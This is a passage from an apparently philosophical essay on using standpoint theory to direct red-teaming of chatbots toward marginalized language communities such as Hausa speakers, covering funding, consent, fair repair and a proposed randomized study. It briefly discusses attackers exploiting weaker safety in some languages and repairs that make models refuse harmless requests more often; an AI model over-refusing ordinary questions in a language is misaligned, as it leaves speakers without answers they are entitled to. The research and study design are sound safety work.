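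Pinnick makes a related criticism of Harding, who accepts many marginalized standpoints, including some that conflict. Pinnick calls this "Plethora Epistemology" and says it gives scientists no advice, although they don't have the resources to pursue every theory and need to know which are best. Developers also can't assume that people who suffer one kind of disadvantage will speak for those who suffer other kinds. Hundleby says in *Thinking Outside-In* that experience of one type of oppression doesn't guarantee sensitivity to other types, though it gives people something to build on. A Hausa-speaking man might notice a chatbot's bad medical advice but never see how it answers women's questions about marriage.

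Wylie answers that researchers have to investigate which standpoints help with a given project, but this is of little use to someone who has to spend the budget first. More practically, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what a complete standpoint theory must specify, including the social location, the subjects on which it gives an advantage, what produces the advantage, and whose perspectives it improves on. A developer can ask for this information before funding a project.

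A proposal might start from Hausa speakers who ask chatbots about medicines because the nearest doctor is far away. It would claim that, on health advice, regular use with real consequences gives them an advantage over testers who have a doctor and write in English. A proposal to start from the most oppressed group would be much weaker, because its members may have no access to a chatbot and therefore little evidence about how it behaves. The amount of text in a language is also a poor guide to where to start, as Singlish shows.

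Even with good proposals, the developer will make some wrong choices. It could start with small projects in several dissimilar communities and give more money to those that find new faults. Funders usually handle uncertain research this way, and it doesn't require ranking communities by how marginalized they are. The developer would also need to record the projects that found nothing, or its own results would have the same selection problem.

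### Who gains from the search

A community may get very little from a search for faults in its language. Speakers contribute their time, their knowledge of local life and examples of what has gone wrong for them. The developer gets a safer product, and if the fault is general, most of the people who benefit may speak English. Premise 3 makes this worry more serious, because the more general a fault is, the more its discovery helps people outside the community. A fault that puts only Hausa speakers at risk would matter greatly to them but add little support to the five-premise argument.

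The repair can even leave speakers worse off. A developer who wants to stop attackers from using a language could make the model refuse more often in it. Attackers can switch to another language, but people who speak only the first lose answers to ordinary questions. Even Aziz and colleagues' less crude repair made the models refuse slightly more harmless requests.

Consent is difficult because a paid tester can agree to write requests, but can't consent on other speakers' behalf to publishing a weakness that affects millions of them. Asking a representative helps only if that person knows how the others live. In Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticizes deferring to whichever marginalized person is in the room, because it gives disproportionate power to the elite members of oppressed groups. A company may learn a lot by consulting a Nigerian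 professor or software engineer, but they are not the people who rely on a chatbot instead of a doctor.

Leaving a language untested may be worse for its speakers, because they already use these models and a fault that nobody looks for will go on hurting them. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it doesn't justify taking speakers' help and then fixing only the English model. A fair arrangement would pay people properly, repair the fault in their language as well, and check that the repair doesn't block harmless requests there. It would also give speakers some say in when the results become public, though they shouldn't be able to keep a danger to other people secret.

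Standpoint theorists have their own reason to insist on such terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they regard their work as critical theory, which must help oppressed people understand their problems and give them something they can use to improve their condition. A project that collected reports of faults from Hausa speakers and gave them nothing in return would fail this standard, however many faults it found.

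A developer who cares only about finding faults should worry about extraction too. According to the encyclopedia, ethnographers may need to win people's trust before those people will speak openly, and subordinated groups can have strategic reasons to hide what they know from dominant ones. Speakers who see no benefit from the first round of research may give polite, useless answers in the second. The method could then look productive in a short trial but fail as a long-term policy.

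### A study that would settle more

A better test of premise 5 would give four groups of teams equal budgets but different starting points. The first group would start with an English list of harms and automated search, the second with a systematic sample of unfamiliar inputs, and the third with critics recruited from varied professions and countries. The fourth would spend its first weeks with people the models serve badly and take its questions from their situation. Every team could then use any tools it liked, including translation and automated search, so that only the starting points differed.

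The organizers should assign the starting points at random, since otherwise the most capable teams might all choose the same one. Random assignment is possible if Tilton is right that members of dominant groups can reach marginalized standpoints. In case she's wrong, half of the teams at each starting point could include members of the communities concerned. If those teams did better from every starting point, the improvement would be due to who was on the team. It would be due to the starting point if teams that started from badly served people did better with or without those members.

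The study would also have to separate the effects of marginalization from those of local knowledge, which the Nigerian requests did not do. Some teams could start from prosperous Hausa speakers in Abuja, and others from poorer Hausa speakers who depend on a chatbot for advice. If both groups of teams found the same kinds of fault, developers would have a reason to hire people with local knowledge but no particular reason to start from the margins.

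Every team would register its questions before testing them, so that the organizers could count the failures. For each fault, a team would describe what the model does wrong and predict where else the fault should appear. Separate testers, who didn't know which team made the prediction, would check it in other languages, in English and on unfamiliar inputs that have nothing to do with language. They would need harmless requests as a control and native speakers to check the answers. The blinding would be imperfect, because a fault that involves a Hausa idiom would reveal its origin. An editor could remove such details from the general prediction, but must not improve the prediction in the process.

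The scoring should reward depth of evidence as well as transfer. Wylie distinguishes empirical depth (fidelity to detailed local evidence) from empirical breadth (how far a claim extends to other areas) and points out that researchers often have to trade one for the other. A serious fault confined to Hausa should score high on depth and low on breadth. Premise 5 depends mostly on breadth, but speakers and developers need both scores to decide what to fix. The organizers should also count the faults that only one group of teams found, since the case for giving research from the margins a share of the budget depends on what the other methods would miss.

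Such a study would have to be large. If the true success rates were the invented 11 and 4.5 percent, the organizers would need about 265 questions from each of two starting points to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With ten questions per team, they would need 27 teams for each starting point, and probably more, because questions from the same team tend to resemble each other. A company or government institute could afford a smaller pilot with a few teams, which would give the first real estimate of how often these inquiries find anything general.
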